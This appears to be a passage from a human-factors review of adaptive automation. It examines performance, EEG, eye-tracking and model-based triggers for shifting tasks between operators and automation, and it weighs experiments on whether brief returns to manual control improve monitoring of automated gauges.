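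Using one limit to hand the steering to the computer and another to return it to the pilot cut the number of shifts to four. Two limits prevent repeated switching only if the gap between them is larger than the improvement the automation produces. With limits of 70 and 75, for example, a pilot scoring 69 would jump to 77 as soon as the computer took over and would immediately get the steering back. Chu and Rouse's queueing rule also had separate thresholds for starting and stopping the automation.

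Under the two limits, she still gets the steering back after the seventh minute, when she happens to answer 82% of the lights, one minute before her worst score. The dwell time prevents this and leaves only two shifts, but it delays help. She gets relief after the second minute under the first rule and only after the fifth under the third. A dwell time can also leave a task with the operator or the automation during an emergency when the other should have it, so a designer would have to let certain events override it.

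Kaber and colleagues used both safeguards in a mild form. Their two limits were two standard deviations apart, and shifts took place only at the end of a full minute. Chance can still cause shifts under such a rule. If a student's scores followed a bell curve, they would fall below the lower limit in about one minute in six and above the upper limit in another one in six, even if her workload never changed. That would produce about three shifts in 20 minutes.

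In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation* (1995), Scallen, Hancock and Duley concluded that excessively short cycles disrupt performance when people have several tasks. Cycle length affected tracking overall, but not in the 15 seconds after each spell of automation, and it did not affect fuel management or monitoring. These results support setting a minimum dwell time but do not establish how long it should be, which probably depends on the task.

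*Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, compared two triggers, performance and heart rate, each combined with two ways of adapting, handing over a function completely or changing it partially. In the first experiment, people made fewer errors with adaptive allocation than without it. Combining the heart-rate trigger with partial change produced nearly 114% more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another. The results therefore do not show that performance is generally a better trigger than heart rate.

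The second experiment followed the level of automation over time to see when it stabilised. Lagu found no strong evidence that it did so within 30 minutes, so could not draw conclusions about the main effects of the trigger or the way of adapting. Further analyses suggested that the type of trigger affected when stabilisation began, but these were exploratory. Lagu measured how long the system took to settle and did not test remedies such as separate limits or a dwell time. The result raises a concern about experiments with short trials. The students in Kaber and colleagues' study worked for 20 minutes at a time, so the level of automation may not have stabilised.

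The same method can also return a task to the operator when they monitor it badly, as Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy arranged for one group in a 1996 experiment.

### Acting before the score falls

Critics object that a performance trigger responds only when the operator is already in trouble. Monitoring a secondary task, such as responding to lights, partly addresses this, because a pilot will usually start missing lights before she starts steering badly. But the system still needs time to collect a reliable score and shift the task, and the pilot needs time to notice the shift and adjust to it. Each safeguard against switching the task back and forth adds to the delay.

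A queueing model like Chu and Rouse's can predict a fall in performance. But Parasuraman and colleagues cautioned that a model is only as good as the theory behind it, and that a complex job may need many models. They suggested that a hybrid might combine the benefits of modelling and measurement. For example, a system could use a model to decide when to prepare help and a measurement to confirm that the operator needs it.

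Researchers in air traffic control have tried a different early sign, the quality of the controller's decisions. The mechanism in *Adaptive automation based on air traffic controller decision making* assesses those decisions to bring in support before workload rises, because a poor decision tends to create more work later. For instance, a controller who sends two aircraft towards each other will have to separate them in a few minutes. In an experiment with simulated traffic control, the adaptive support increased efficiency and safety compared with manual control. A lower threshold made the automation intervene more often, so the designer had to weigh earlier help against more interruptions.

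Judging decisions is harder than counting missed lights, because the system needs its own standard of a good decision and the controller may have a sound reason to depart from it. *Evaluation of a decision based invocation strategy* (2022) suggested that it may be more fruitful to help controllers integrate information and leave the decisions entirely to them. That would avoid arguments over who was right, but the table in Kaber and colleagues' experiment was also an information aid, and it added to the students' load. A designer who follows this advice would have to check that the display frees attention before letting a workload score control it.

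### Computing the rule instead of setting it by hand

In all these systems a person chose the limits. In a more recent approach, a computer works out when the automation should step in. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) proposes a method for systems in which people and machines share control, and tries it on a simplified driving scenario. In the scenario, a car steps in only to prevent collisions. If it detects early that the driver is inattentive, a slight alert may be enough, but if she doesn't respond, it has to brake. To make this safe, the designer needs to know how much the car must be able to observe about the driver and what it must be able to do.

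The method starts with a simulated driver, built in a program called ACT-R that models how people perceive, think and act in steps of about 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm presents the simulated driver with sequences of situations and records its responses. When two histories lead to the same responses from then on, the algorithm treats them as the same state. It builds a simple map of the driver's states, such as attentive or distracted, and of what moves the driver from one to another. It then tests the map on many random sequences and corrects it whenever the simulated driver responds differently.

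Next, the computer treats driving as a game between the automation and everything it can't control, including the driver. It searches for a strategy that keeps the car out of every unsafe state whatever the driver does, as long as her behaviour stays within the map. The strategy specifies which action the automation should take in each state, and when. If no such strategy exists, the designer can learn a more detailed map or give the automation more actions, which amounts to a higher level of automation. Finally, the designer tests the strategy against the full simulated driver, because the map leaves out much of her behaviour.

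This has an advantage over a limit on a score because the designer states what must never happen and the computer calculates the timing. Since the game includes clocks, a designer could probably add a minimum dwell time as another condition. But the method works out the strategy during design and does not keep learning from the driver. Its guarantee covers only drivers who behave as the map predicts, and the map comes from a simulation of a human. Hajnorouzi and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They had not yet applied the step that feeds failures back into the learning, and they cannot guarantee that repeating it would ever converge on a satisfactory map. A real driver who is tired in a way that ACT-R doesn't reproduce could fall outside the map, and a measured trigger would be most useful for such a driver.

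## Shifts triggered by brain and body signals

Performance triggers work only when the operator is doing something the system can score. A pilot supervising reliable automation may touch nothing for ten minutes, which leaves the system without scores when it is most important to check whether she is still paying attention. Her brain, heart and eyes still produce signals during that time. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues argue for physiological triggers because people in many complex jobs think a great deal but do little that a computer can log, and because sensors can take readings without interrupting them.

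Brain and body signals are harder to interpret than performance scores. A missed warning light is a mistake for any pilot, but a faster heartbeat may come from a heavy workload, fear or coffee. A designer has to work out what a signal means for a particular operator before using it to shift tasks.

### The NASA engagement loop

*Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task* (Pope, Bogart and Bartolome, 1995), from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes a system that shifts tasks according to the operator's electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the voltages that brain activity produces on the scalp. Researchers divide the EEG into frequency bands, including theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 22). When people become more involved in a task, beta activity usually increases while alpha and theta activity decrease, and the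 pattern reverses when they lose interest.

Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, describe a later version of the loop, which works like this:

1. Electrodes in a cap pick up the EEG at four sites on the top and towards the back of the head.
2. A computer calculates the power in each band, which is a measure of how strong its waves are, and combines the four sites.
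3. It calculates an engagement index: 20 × beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power).
4. It averages the index over the last 20 seconds and updates the average every 2 seconds. It leaves out any stretch with very large voltages, which probably come from a blink or a movement.
5. It compares the average with the operator's own baseline, recorded before the task.
6. If the index is below the baseline, the operator gets the tracking task. If it is above, the computer does the tracking.

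Suppose a pilot's baseline index is 8. Her theta power is 30, her alpha power 40 and her beta power 20, so her index is 20 × 20 ÷ 70, or 5.7. This is below her baseline, so the computer gives her the steering. A few minutes later her theta power is 22, her alpha power 28 and her beta power 30. Her index is now 20 × 30 ÷ 50, or 12, which is above her baseline, so the computer takes the steering back. The units of power cancel out. Bailey and colleagues give the index a range of about 2 to 20.

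Averaging steadies the index but also delays it. Each update replaces a tenth of the old data. If the pilot's index jumps instantly from 6 to 12, the average doesn't pass 8 until the fourth update, about eight seconds later. If the index rises only to 9, the average takes seven updates, or 14 seconds, to pass 8.

Pope and colleagues' original system automated the tracking when the index was rising and returned it when the index was falling, without comparing the index with a personal baseline. Prinzel and colleagues point out that this rule can take a task away from an operator who is barely engaged, as it would if our pilot's index rose from 3 to 4. Comparing her index with a baseline prevents that, and a designer could also use the distance from the baseline to choose among several levels of automation.

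### Running the loop backwards

The Langley researchers had no independent measure of engagement to check the index against, so they judged it by how the loop behaved. The rule in step 6 is negative feedback, like a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Under positive feedback, the researchers reversed the rule, giving the operator the tracking task when her index was high and taking it away when her index was low.

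If the index had no connection with the tracking task, it would cross the baseline about equally often under negative and positive feedback, so both rules would produce about the same number of shifts. If tracking by hand raises the index and watching the automation lowers it, negative feedback should keep returning the index to the baseline, with many short spells in each mode. Positive feedback should push the index away from the baseline, making the spells longer and more irregular.

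Pope and colleagues ran the feedback loop with four candidate formulas and three control formulas, and beta ÷ (alpha + theta) performed best. Freeman (1995) noted in *Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* that they had tested only six people, and he repeated the comparison with 36 students. He compared three formulas, with 12 students using each. Every student alternated between four-minute blocks of negative and positive feedback for three 16-minute trials. With beta ÷ (alpha + theta), negative feedback consistently produced more shifts than positive feedback. The other two formulas, beta ÷ alpha and 1 ÷ alpha, showed no consistent pattern.

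Freeman also measured how well the students tracked when they had control. Their average error was about 8% lower under negative feedback (11.07) than under positive feedback (12.03). Because of technical problems, he had tracking data from only 18 students, six for each formula. The improvement did not depend significantly on the formula, so his data are not good evidence that it came from the one that had passed the feedback test. With six students per formula, though, he could easily have missed a real difference.

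The feedback test also doesn't establish that the index measures engagement. The index responds to the change between manual and automatic tracking, but engagement may not be the reason. Steering with a joystick takes continuous muscle activity, and electrical signals from muscles in the scalp, face and neck overlap with the beta band. For the pilot with theta at 30, alpha at 40 and beta at 20, tension while steering that added 10 to her beta reading would raise her index from 5.7 to 8.6, above her baseline, with no change in her brain activity. An index that measured only muscle tension would pass the test, because it would rise in manual mode and fall in automatic mode. The rule for discarding large voltages would catch a sudden jerk but might miss steady, mild tension.

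### Comparing the brain signal with a borrowed schedule

A loop with more shifts also gives the operator more fresh starts on the tracking task, which alone might improve her tracking. Prinzel and colleagues used yoked control to check this. In one group of 12 students, each student's own EEG triggered shifts of the tracking task. Each of 12 others got the same schedule of shifts as one of those students. A third group of 12 got as many shifts as the first group, but at random times. Everyone did one 16-minute trial under negative feedback and one under positive feedback, or the copied or random equivalents. While tracking, they listened to a tone every second and counted the rare high ones.

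Prinzel and colleagues also recorded the P300, a change in the EEG about 300 milliseconds after a rare event that a person is watching or listening for. It tends to be smaller when another task takes up the person's capacity, so a large P300 suggests spare capacity.

| | Own EEG | Copied schedule | Random schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error, both trials | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
| Workload rating, both trials | 63.70 | 88.04 | 88.50 |
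| High tones counted (of 96), negative feedback | 94.32 | 87.32 | 84.98 |
| High tones counted (of 96), positive feedback | 83.29 | 85.32 | 84.32 |
| Size of P300, negative feedback | 4.40 | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| Size of P300, positive feedback | 1.75 | 1.99 | 2.10 |

Students whose own EEG controlled the shifts under negative feedback had lower tracking error and rated their workload lower than students in any other group. This is the best evidence that shifts should be timed to the operator's own brain signals, because the yoked students had the same number of shifts at the same moments, regardless of their own EEG. The P300 results are especially useful because a larger response to a tone suggests spare capacity, while tracking error can be lower for many reasons.

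Prinzel and colleagues report mean workload ratings of 72.50 under negative feedback and 87.66 under positive feedback for the group whose shifts followed its own EEG. These cannot average to the 63.70 that they also report for that group, but they fit exactly if they are averages over all three groups. In that case, if the other two groups rated both trials at about 88, the first group must have given ratings of about 41 under negative feedback and 86 under positive feedback. This very large effect needs replication, since the group had only 12 people and differed from the others only in the timing of its shifts.

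Under negative feedback, the loop also shifted the task about 69 times in 16 minutes for the students, or once every 14 seconds. The 20-second average therefore usually mixed brain activity from manual and automated spells. The system had a single limit and apparently no minimum time between shifts, and the researchers wanted frequent shifts under negative feedback because these were the sign of a working index. A pilot would probably find it intolerable to gain and lose the steering about twice a minute.

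Two other yoked experiments were less favourable. Freeman (2000), in *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, tested the loop without a joystick because he was unsure how continuous movement affected it. Seventy students watched pairs of vertical lines flash on a screen for 40 minutes and responded when the lines were slightly longer than usual. Under negative feedback, the lines appeared 60 times a minute when a student's index fell well below her baseline, 6 times a minute when it rose well above, and 20 times a minute in between. Students under negative feedback sustained their performance better than those under positive feedback, but the yoked partners of the negative-feedback students did about as well. Freeman suggested that the changing pace might have kept people alert even when it didn't follow their brain signals.

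Bailey and colleagues returned to the tracking task with 40 students. Half triggered the shifts with their own EEG, and the other half were yoked to them. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups. They then compared the brain-triggered system with one that the operator switched by hand.

The benefit may also depend on how hard the work is. In *A Closed-Loop System for Examining Psychophysiological Measures for Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2000) had people do either one or three tasks from the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They found that the loop could moderate engagement, with significant effects on performance and workload as the load rose. But Prinzel, Pope and Freeman (2001) cite an earlier experiment in which adaptive allocation improved performance only when workload was very low or very high, and made it worse at levels in between.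 A loop that shifts a task every few seconds, whenever the index crosses the baseline, would intervene often at those middle levels.

### Using the P300 as a trigger

Prinzel and colleagues also wanted to know whether the P300 could trigger shifts. A system could store a pilot's usual response to a task and automate a task when her current response became much smaller. But the P300 to a single tone is hard to pick out from the rest of the EEG, so researchers using flight simulators typically average 50 to 100 responses. If a rare tone sounds every ten seconds, as it did on average in the yoked experiment, 50 responses take more than eight minutes to collect.

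Arthur Kramer and Darryl Humphrey reported in 1994 that they could tell two levels of workload apart with 90% accuracy from 1 to 11 seconds of data, in an experiment that combined monitoring with mental arithmetic. But when Fowler had people fly simulated landings in 1994, turbulence and shortage of oxygen made their flying steadily worse, and the size of the P300, a brain response to a stimulus, was not strongly related to how well they flew. The timing of the P300 was a better guide to their performance. Measuring the P300 also usually requires an extra task such as counting tones, which gives more work to an operator who may already have too much.

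### Drift, and engagement in the wrong thing

Like a personal limit on a performance score, a personal baseline can go out of date. Freeman had ten of his students watch lines appear at a constant six a minute for 40 minutes. Their index dropped sharply in the second and third ten-minute periods, then rose in the last one. A loop with a fixed baseline would have responded to these swings as if the task had changed.

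The way researchers record the baseline also matters. In Prinzel and colleagues' experiment, the students sat quietly before the task, first with their eyes open and then with their eyes closed. Closing the eyes increases alpha activity, which lowers the index, so this baseline might be too low for someone at work. If it were far too low, the system would keep the task automated almost all the time. That did not happen, as the students spent about as long in manual mode (8.15 minutes) as in automatic (7.45 minutes). But a pilot's resting index may change from day to day, for example after a bad night's sleep, so she would have to repeat the recording.

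Frequent shifts may also change the index by themselves. In Freeman's experiment, students who saw the lines at a constant 60 a minute had an index between 5.7 and 5.9. When the pace kept changing, the index during the fast spells, also at 60 a minute, was between 7 and 9. It was higher because the fast spells alternated with slower ones, so part of what a loop measures may be a reaction to the changes it makes.

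Even an accurate measure of engagement would not measure awareness. Freeman's fast-pace group had more beta activity than the group that saw six pairs of lines a minute, but it detected a smaller share of the longer lines. He concluded that the fast pace made people more aroused and less able to attend. A pilot might also be working hard on one faulty gauge while a fuel tank runs dry. Her deep engagement would raise her EEG index, and the loop would automate the steering. This would free some of her attention, but the index would not distinguish her from a pilot who was working equally hard and following all the gauges.

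### Signals that suit the individual

A computer can learn what high workload looks like in each operator instead of using one formula for everyone. *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task* (2007), by Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell, reports a test of this approach with operators who supervised simulated uninhabited aircraft. An artificial neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, classified their physiological signals as high or low workload in real time, and the system helped them when it detected high workload.

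Wilson and Russell trained the system to step in at a difficulty set for each operator, and compared this with a difficulty based on the group's average. Help improved performance in both cases, but more so with the individual setting. It also improved performance more than help at random times did, which makes their case stronger than a comparison of help with no help would. The task was also closer to real work than tracking a target on a screen.

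Ting and colleagues (2010) used a fuzzy model to estimate the state of operators running a simulated cabin air system, and a controller changed the level of automation accordingly. A fuzzy model uses degrees of membership in categories such as "high" and "low" instead of a single cut-off, so an operator can count as somewhat strained and mostly coping at the same time. The model's inputs were an EEG measure of task load and a measure of heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall when people make a mental effort. A gradual scale suits a job where the system can share out a process bit by bit, but someone still has to decide what counts as "high" for each operator, which raises the same problems as setting a threshold.

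Researchers have since tested EEG triggers in realistic simulations of air traffic control. Aricò and colleagues (2016) had 12 student controllers work with and without automated support that came on when an EEG index showed high workload. The support came on mostly during the demanding periods, and the controllers' workload fell. Di Flumeri and colleagues (2019) instead addressed the out-of-the-loop problem. Their system used EEG and eye tracking to estimate the vigilance of 14 professional controllers who were supervising a highly automated display, and lowered the level of automation when vigilance dropped. The controllers' vigilance declined less with the system on than with it off.

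Both studies used more realistic tasks and better-qualified participants than the Langley experiments. But both compared the adaptive system with no adaptation, so they cannot show that shifting tasks in response to brain signals works better than shifting them on a fixed schedule. A controller who gets some manual work back every ten minutes might stay just as vigilant. Di Flumeri and colleagues' result is also better evidence about alertness than about awareness, since a controller can be wide awake and still have the wrong picture of the traffic.

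### Where the operator is looking

Eye movements are more specific than an EEG index because they show which object has the operator's attention. Gartenberg and colleagues used them in the hybrid trigger that warned students about hazards in the path of their drones. Every half second, a model used three measures to calculate the probability that a drone would be damaged: how long the student took to look at the objects involved, how often she looked at irrelevant ones, and how much time remained before the drone reached the hazard. When the probability was high enough, the hazard flashed.

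In an experiment with 22 students, Gartenberg and colleagues used the same model to time warnings for two groups. One group saw the correct hazard flash, while the other saw one of the 18 hazards flash at random. The drones suffered an average of 1.86 instances of damage with the correct warnings and 3.95 with the random ones. Students looked at 61% of the correct warnings but only 25% of the random ones, so they had evidently learned to ignore warnings that were usually wrong.

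The experiment shows that a trigger has to identify the right object as well as the right moment. It is weaker evidence of how much the correct warnings helped, because the gap between the groups may come partly from warnings that flashed in the wrong place and drew attention away from the real danger.

Gaze is more closely related than workload to perception, the first level of situation awareness. If a pilot has not looked at the fuel gauge for five minutes, she almost certainly doesn't know its current reading. Looking at the gauge is weaker evidence that she does know it, because she may be thinking about something else.

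### Predicting awareness itself

A trigger based on awareness would have to estimate what SAGAT measures, but without freezing the task. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tested how far this is possible. They fitted 31 people with six kinds of sensor, which recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG), blood oxygen in the front of the brain (using light sources on the forehead), eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance. Each participant spent 24 minutes on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery with extra rules that made some faults cause others, so that participants had something to understand and predict. For example, if both flight computers failed, the autopilot disconnected.

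The simulation froze 12 times, at intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes, and each time participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. Smith and colleagues adjusted the scores for the difficulty of each question. They then built models to predict the scores from the signals, and tested each model on data they had not used to build it.

They report a measure called Q². A value of 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 means that the model does no better than always guessing the average score, and a negative value means that it does worse. These are their results:

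| | Perceiving | Understanding | Projecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with all six sensors | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| One model per sensor, then combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| EEG and eye tracking, combined | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| EEG alone | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Eye tracking alone | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

When Smith and colleagues shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the signals, the models did worse than guessing the average, so the signals do contain information about awareness. Surprisingly, eye tracking was no better at predicting what people had perceived than what they could foresee. This may be because Smith and colleagues used general features of the eye movements, such as how long people looked at one point and how often they blinked, rather than a record of which gauge they had looked at.

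The predictions are still rough. The single model with all six sensors missed the total score by an average of 0.61 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, always guessing the average would miss by about 0.8. Smith and colleagues say their result may not yet be useful for intervening in real time.

A working system may well do worse than these figures suggest, because every participant appeared in both the data used to build the models and the data used to test them. A model could therefore learn that a person with a particular pattern of signals tends to score well, without detecting when that person's awareness drops. Shuffling all the scores doesn't rule this out, because it would also break the link between a person's signals and their usual score. Smith and colleagues left out one participant at a time when choosing among models, but the published figures do not come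 from predictions about new people.

Timing is also a problem. Single SAGAT scores are noisy, so the analysis averaged each score over three neighbouring trials, about six minutes of work. The average apparently included the following trial, which would not be available to a live system. Smith and colleagues also cleaned the whole EEG recording at once. A live trigger would have to detect a lapse within seconds, using a cleaning method that needs only past data.

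The sensors would also have to work outside the laboratory. The EEG took the longest to fit because its electrodes need to be wet, and movement disturbs its signal. Smith and colleagues think it would be hard to use wherever the operator cannot sit still at a workstation. They could drop any other single sensor without making predictions significantly worse, but predictions of the total score got significantly worse without the EEG. Dry electrodes might help, though they would have to be tested in the same way.

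Even with a better prediction, the designer would have to decide which way to shift the task. Smith and colleagues suggest gradually removing automation as awareness falls, to involve the operator more, but taking over her tasks if her awareness becomes critically low, because she is then likely to make mistakes. The system would have to distinguish low from critically low awareness, since they call for opposite shifts. Otherwise it could hand the steering to a pilot who had lost track of where the aircraft was heading.

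## Whether a brief return to manual control restores monitoring

In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America tested whether a period of manual control makes people better at monitoring a task after the computer takes it over again. They first measured how poorly people monitor an automated task.

### How much people miss

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults steer and manage fuel by hand on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery while a computer monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer strayed from the middle of its gauge. Usually the computer detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed to detect the fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer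 and press the key for that gauge before the simulation reset it.

The researchers varied how reliable the computer was. In one group its reliability never changed. For half of these people it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%), and for the other half it caught nine (56.25%). In the second group its reliability alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% from one block to the next. Everyone knew that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

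The psychologist Ellen Langer used the term "premature cognitive commitment" for a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter a device and that hardens each time they encounter it in the same way. Drawing on this idea, Parasuraman and colleagues expected people to stop questioning a computer that always performed the same way and to keep checking one whose performance varied.

The two groups' detection of automation failures did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the group with changing automation caught significantly more failures. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate under constant automation stayed low. In the 1993 collection that Morrison edited, Parasuraman and colleagues reported that people detected about 32% of failures under constant automation, compared with over 75% when they monitored the gauges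 manually. The deficit appeared after about 20 minutes.

People with the changing computer steered and managed fuel as well as the constant group did, so they did not achieve this by neglecting their other work. Having more failures to practise on does not explain it either, because within the constant group, people whose computer missed seven faults per block caught no larger share of them than people whose computer missed two. That comparison is weak, since there were probably only about six people on each side, and someone with two faults to catch can only score 0, 50 or 100% in a block.

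While the computer is working, the operator's misses hardly affect the overall result. In both groups the computer left an average of 4.5 faults per block to the participant. A participant who catches 32% of those brings the combined total to about 81% of all faults, and one who catches 80% brings it to about 94%. The gap becomes much wider if the computer breaks down. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched it off to imitate a sudden failure. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the group used to a changing computer.

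Flying experience reduced the problem but did not remove it. Eight pilots caught about 70% of the faults when working by hand and about 55% of the faults that the automation missed.

### Ten minutes with the gauges

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried a return to manual control as a remedy. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand for three 30-minute sessions while the computer watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The groups differed in what happened in the middle of the second session, between minutes 40 and 50:

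- In the model-based group, everyone watched the gauges by hand for those ten minutes. The "model" was the assumption that monitoring would have declined by then.
- In the performance-based group, participants took the gauges back only if their monitoring up to that point had fallen short of a criterion.
- In the control groups, the computer kept the gauges throughout.

The researchers had already described an experiment of this design in Morrison's collection, possibly with the same participants, and the figures here come from that account. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, were divided into three groups, so there were about six in each. In the first 40 minutes all three groups caught about 35% of the computer's failures. During the ten manual minutes both adaptive groups caught many more faults, as expected from the earlier results for manual monitoring. In the next ten minutes,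 when the computer was handling the gauges again, the adaptive groups caught about 60% of its failures and the control group about 30%.

One chapter in the collection reports that the gain shrank over the remaining blocks, much as monitoring had declined in the first place. The gain had not disappeared when the experiment ended, 40 minutes after the return. Another chapter reports that the benefit averaged "about 62%" for the two adaptive groups. This fits the first account if it is the relative improvement, since 35% raised by 62% is about 57%, but not if it is the detection rate after the return, because a group that starts at 60% and declines cannot average 62%.

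The two triggers worked about equally well, and the researchers concluded that designers could choose between them on other grounds, such as workload or what pilots prefer. This doesn't establish that measuring the operator adds nothing, because the two groups received nearly the same treatment. The criterion was a detection rate of 57%, and the average before the return was about 35%, so most people in the performance-based group must have fallen short and received the same ten minutes of manual control as everyone in the model-based group. Pilots, who average about 55%, would be a better test, because some would probably need the return and others wouldn't.

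### Repeating the result

The group repeated the model-based version with experienced pilots. Those who resumed manual control of the gauges had performed like the control group beforehand and caught significantly more failures afterwards.

Another experiment addressed the fading by having participants without flying experience take the gauges back twice, in the fifth and eighth ten-minute blocks. The computer kept the gauges throughout for a control group. Detection was significantly better after the returns than before them. The researchers suggested that a designer could therefore prevent poor monitoring "for an indefinite period of time" by repeating the return at intervals based on how much detection the job requires.

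That goes well beyond two returns in a session of about two hours. They also did not compare these people with others who had only one return, so they could not measure what the second one added. A pilot who gets the gauges back every half hour might come to see the return as routine, and if the return works by breaking a routine, it would lose its effect.

These experiments all came from the same laboratory and used the same simulation. In a later test, taking the monitoring task back from automation had no significant effect on monitoring. Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) ran this test with Mustapha Mouloua, who had also worked on the 1996 experiment. *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* compared the original task battery with NASA's revised version, MATB-II, using both old cathode-ray monitors and flat LCD screens to stay close to the historical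 conditions. The sixty participants were split into five groups. Four groups, one for each combination of battery and screen, took the monitoring task back halfway through, while the fifth used the original battery on a cathode-ray monitor and never took it back.

This is a serious failure to replicate, but it doesn't show that a brief return to manual control is useless. Only one of the other four groups had the same equipment as the control group, so the cleanest comparison involves perhaps 12 people per group. If detection rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a comparison of that size would find a significant difference about 80% of the time if the true gain were 30 points, as it seemed to be in the early 1990s, but only about 30% of the time if it were 15 points. The 2013 result is therefore evidence against a gain as large as the original one,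 but only weak evidence against a moderate one. The original estimate came from about six people per group, and estimates that reach significance in such small groups are often too large.

Stader and colleagues found that monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the battery. Detection therefore depends partly on details such as how the gauges look and how they show a fault, and a 60% detection rate in one laboratory is not comparable with 60% in another. A brief return to manual control also has less room to improve detection when faults are easy to see.

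Another limit, which Hilburn pointed out, is that the evidence for better monitoring and better retention of manual skills came mostly from control and monitoring tasks. It is unclear from this evidence whether taking back a planning or decision task has the same effect.

### What the return might change

A participant who takes the gauges back gets ten minutes of practice. She relearns how the pointers normally wander and what a real fault looks like, and gets back into the habit of glancing at the gauges between steering and managing fuel. On this account, the practice refreshes her skill and her mental picture of the system, and she uses both when the computer takes over again.

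She may also change her opinion of the computer. Someone who misses a failure in this simulation cannot find out, because the green light stays on and the pointer soon returns to the middle. She could sit through 40 minutes of failures believing there had been hardly any. When she does the task by hand, she meets a fault about every 37 seconds. If the red light comes on much less often once the computer is back in charge, she can work out that it is missing some faults.

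A third possibility is that the return to manual control works by breaking a routine, in which case almost any interruption would have worked as well. The effect may also come from the instructions. In the reliability experiment, the researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges. If they gave the same instruction in the later experiments, handing the gauges to a participant would have contradicted it by implying that the gauges mattered.

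The researchers can rule out practice on the simulation as a whole and the passage of time, because the control group had as much of both. They can't choose among the other explanations, because the ten manual minutes provide manual practice, information about the computer, a change of routine and a hint about priorities all at once.

People whose computer's performance changed reached detection rates above 80% without taking back the whole monitoring task, so good monitoring of automation does not require a period of manual work. They may have been responding to the change itself or to repeated evidence that the computer's performance could drop, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The timing also counts against refreshed skill as the main cause. People caught far more faults as soon as they monitored the gauges manually, which suggests that they still knew how to do the job, and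 a refreshed skill should not begin to fade within half an hour.

Rest alone does not seem to be enough either. The participants had finished one session and started another before the return to manual control, and they were still missing most failures at the start of the second. The more likely causes are the participant's expectations about the computer or her sense of what she is supposed to attend to. The evidence for this is indirect, and the constant group's failure to catch up fully after the computer broke down fits this explanation less well. That group may have lost some skill or may not have realised that the computer had stopped.

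Three additional groups would help settle this. One would get a different interruption, such as ten minutes in which the computer steers and the operators keep the fuel task. Another would practise with the gauges alone, away from the simulation. The third would stay with the automation but see a message after 40 minutes listing the failures they had missed. If the message worked as well as the return to manual control, a designer could leave the task with the automation and tell the operator what she had overlooked. The system would have to be able to identify its own misses, at least afterwards.

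### Is catching a fault the same as being aware?

A fault in these experiments lasts ten seconds. If a participant glances at the gauges at regular intervals longer than that and recognises any stray pointer she sees, her chance of catching a fault is ten seconds divided by the interval. Looking every 33 seconds would catch 30% of faults, and looking every 17 seconds would catch about 60%. On these assumptions, the gain from the return to manual control is equivalent to looking at the gauges about twice as often.

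Better fault detection is useful, but it belongs to the first of Endsley's levels of situation awareness, perceiving the relevant elements. The participant presses the key that matches the gauge and gets the same result each time. She doesn't need to know why the pressure rose, whether it has anything to do with the fuel, or what will happen if it keeps rising. A missed fault has no consequences in the simulation, so she has none to predict.

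Operators can also miss a signal because they are overloaded rather than inattentive. Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in the first report of the same series, also titled *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had eight people do the gauge task alone, with one other task and with two. Their monitoring got worse with each added task, although the gauges had not changed. Detection rates therefore depend on workload as well as awareness. This matters less for comparing the adaptive groups with the controls after the return, when all were doing the same tasks, but it makes the absolute rates hard to interpret.

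Detection can also rise because participants become more willing to report a fault. A participant who has just learned that the computer misses faults may respond to smaller movements of the pointer, and so catch more real faults but also raise more false alarms. The detection rate alone can't distinguish this from closer monitoring. The difference matters in a cockpit because each false alarm takes the pilot away from another task.

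The laboratory differs most from the cockpit in how often things go wrong. The computer in the reliability experiment missed between two and seven faults every ten minutes. If it had caught 99% of the same number of faults, it would have missed about one an hour. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would be a problem at such rates too, but a 90-minute experiment would then give each participant only one or two failures to catch. In a real cockpit, a pilot who took over monitoring the engine gauges for ten minutes would usually see nothing unusual. If the benefit of manual control depends on encountering faults during those minutes, she might return the task to the automation trusting it more than before.

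## Whether adaptive allocation improves measured situation awareness

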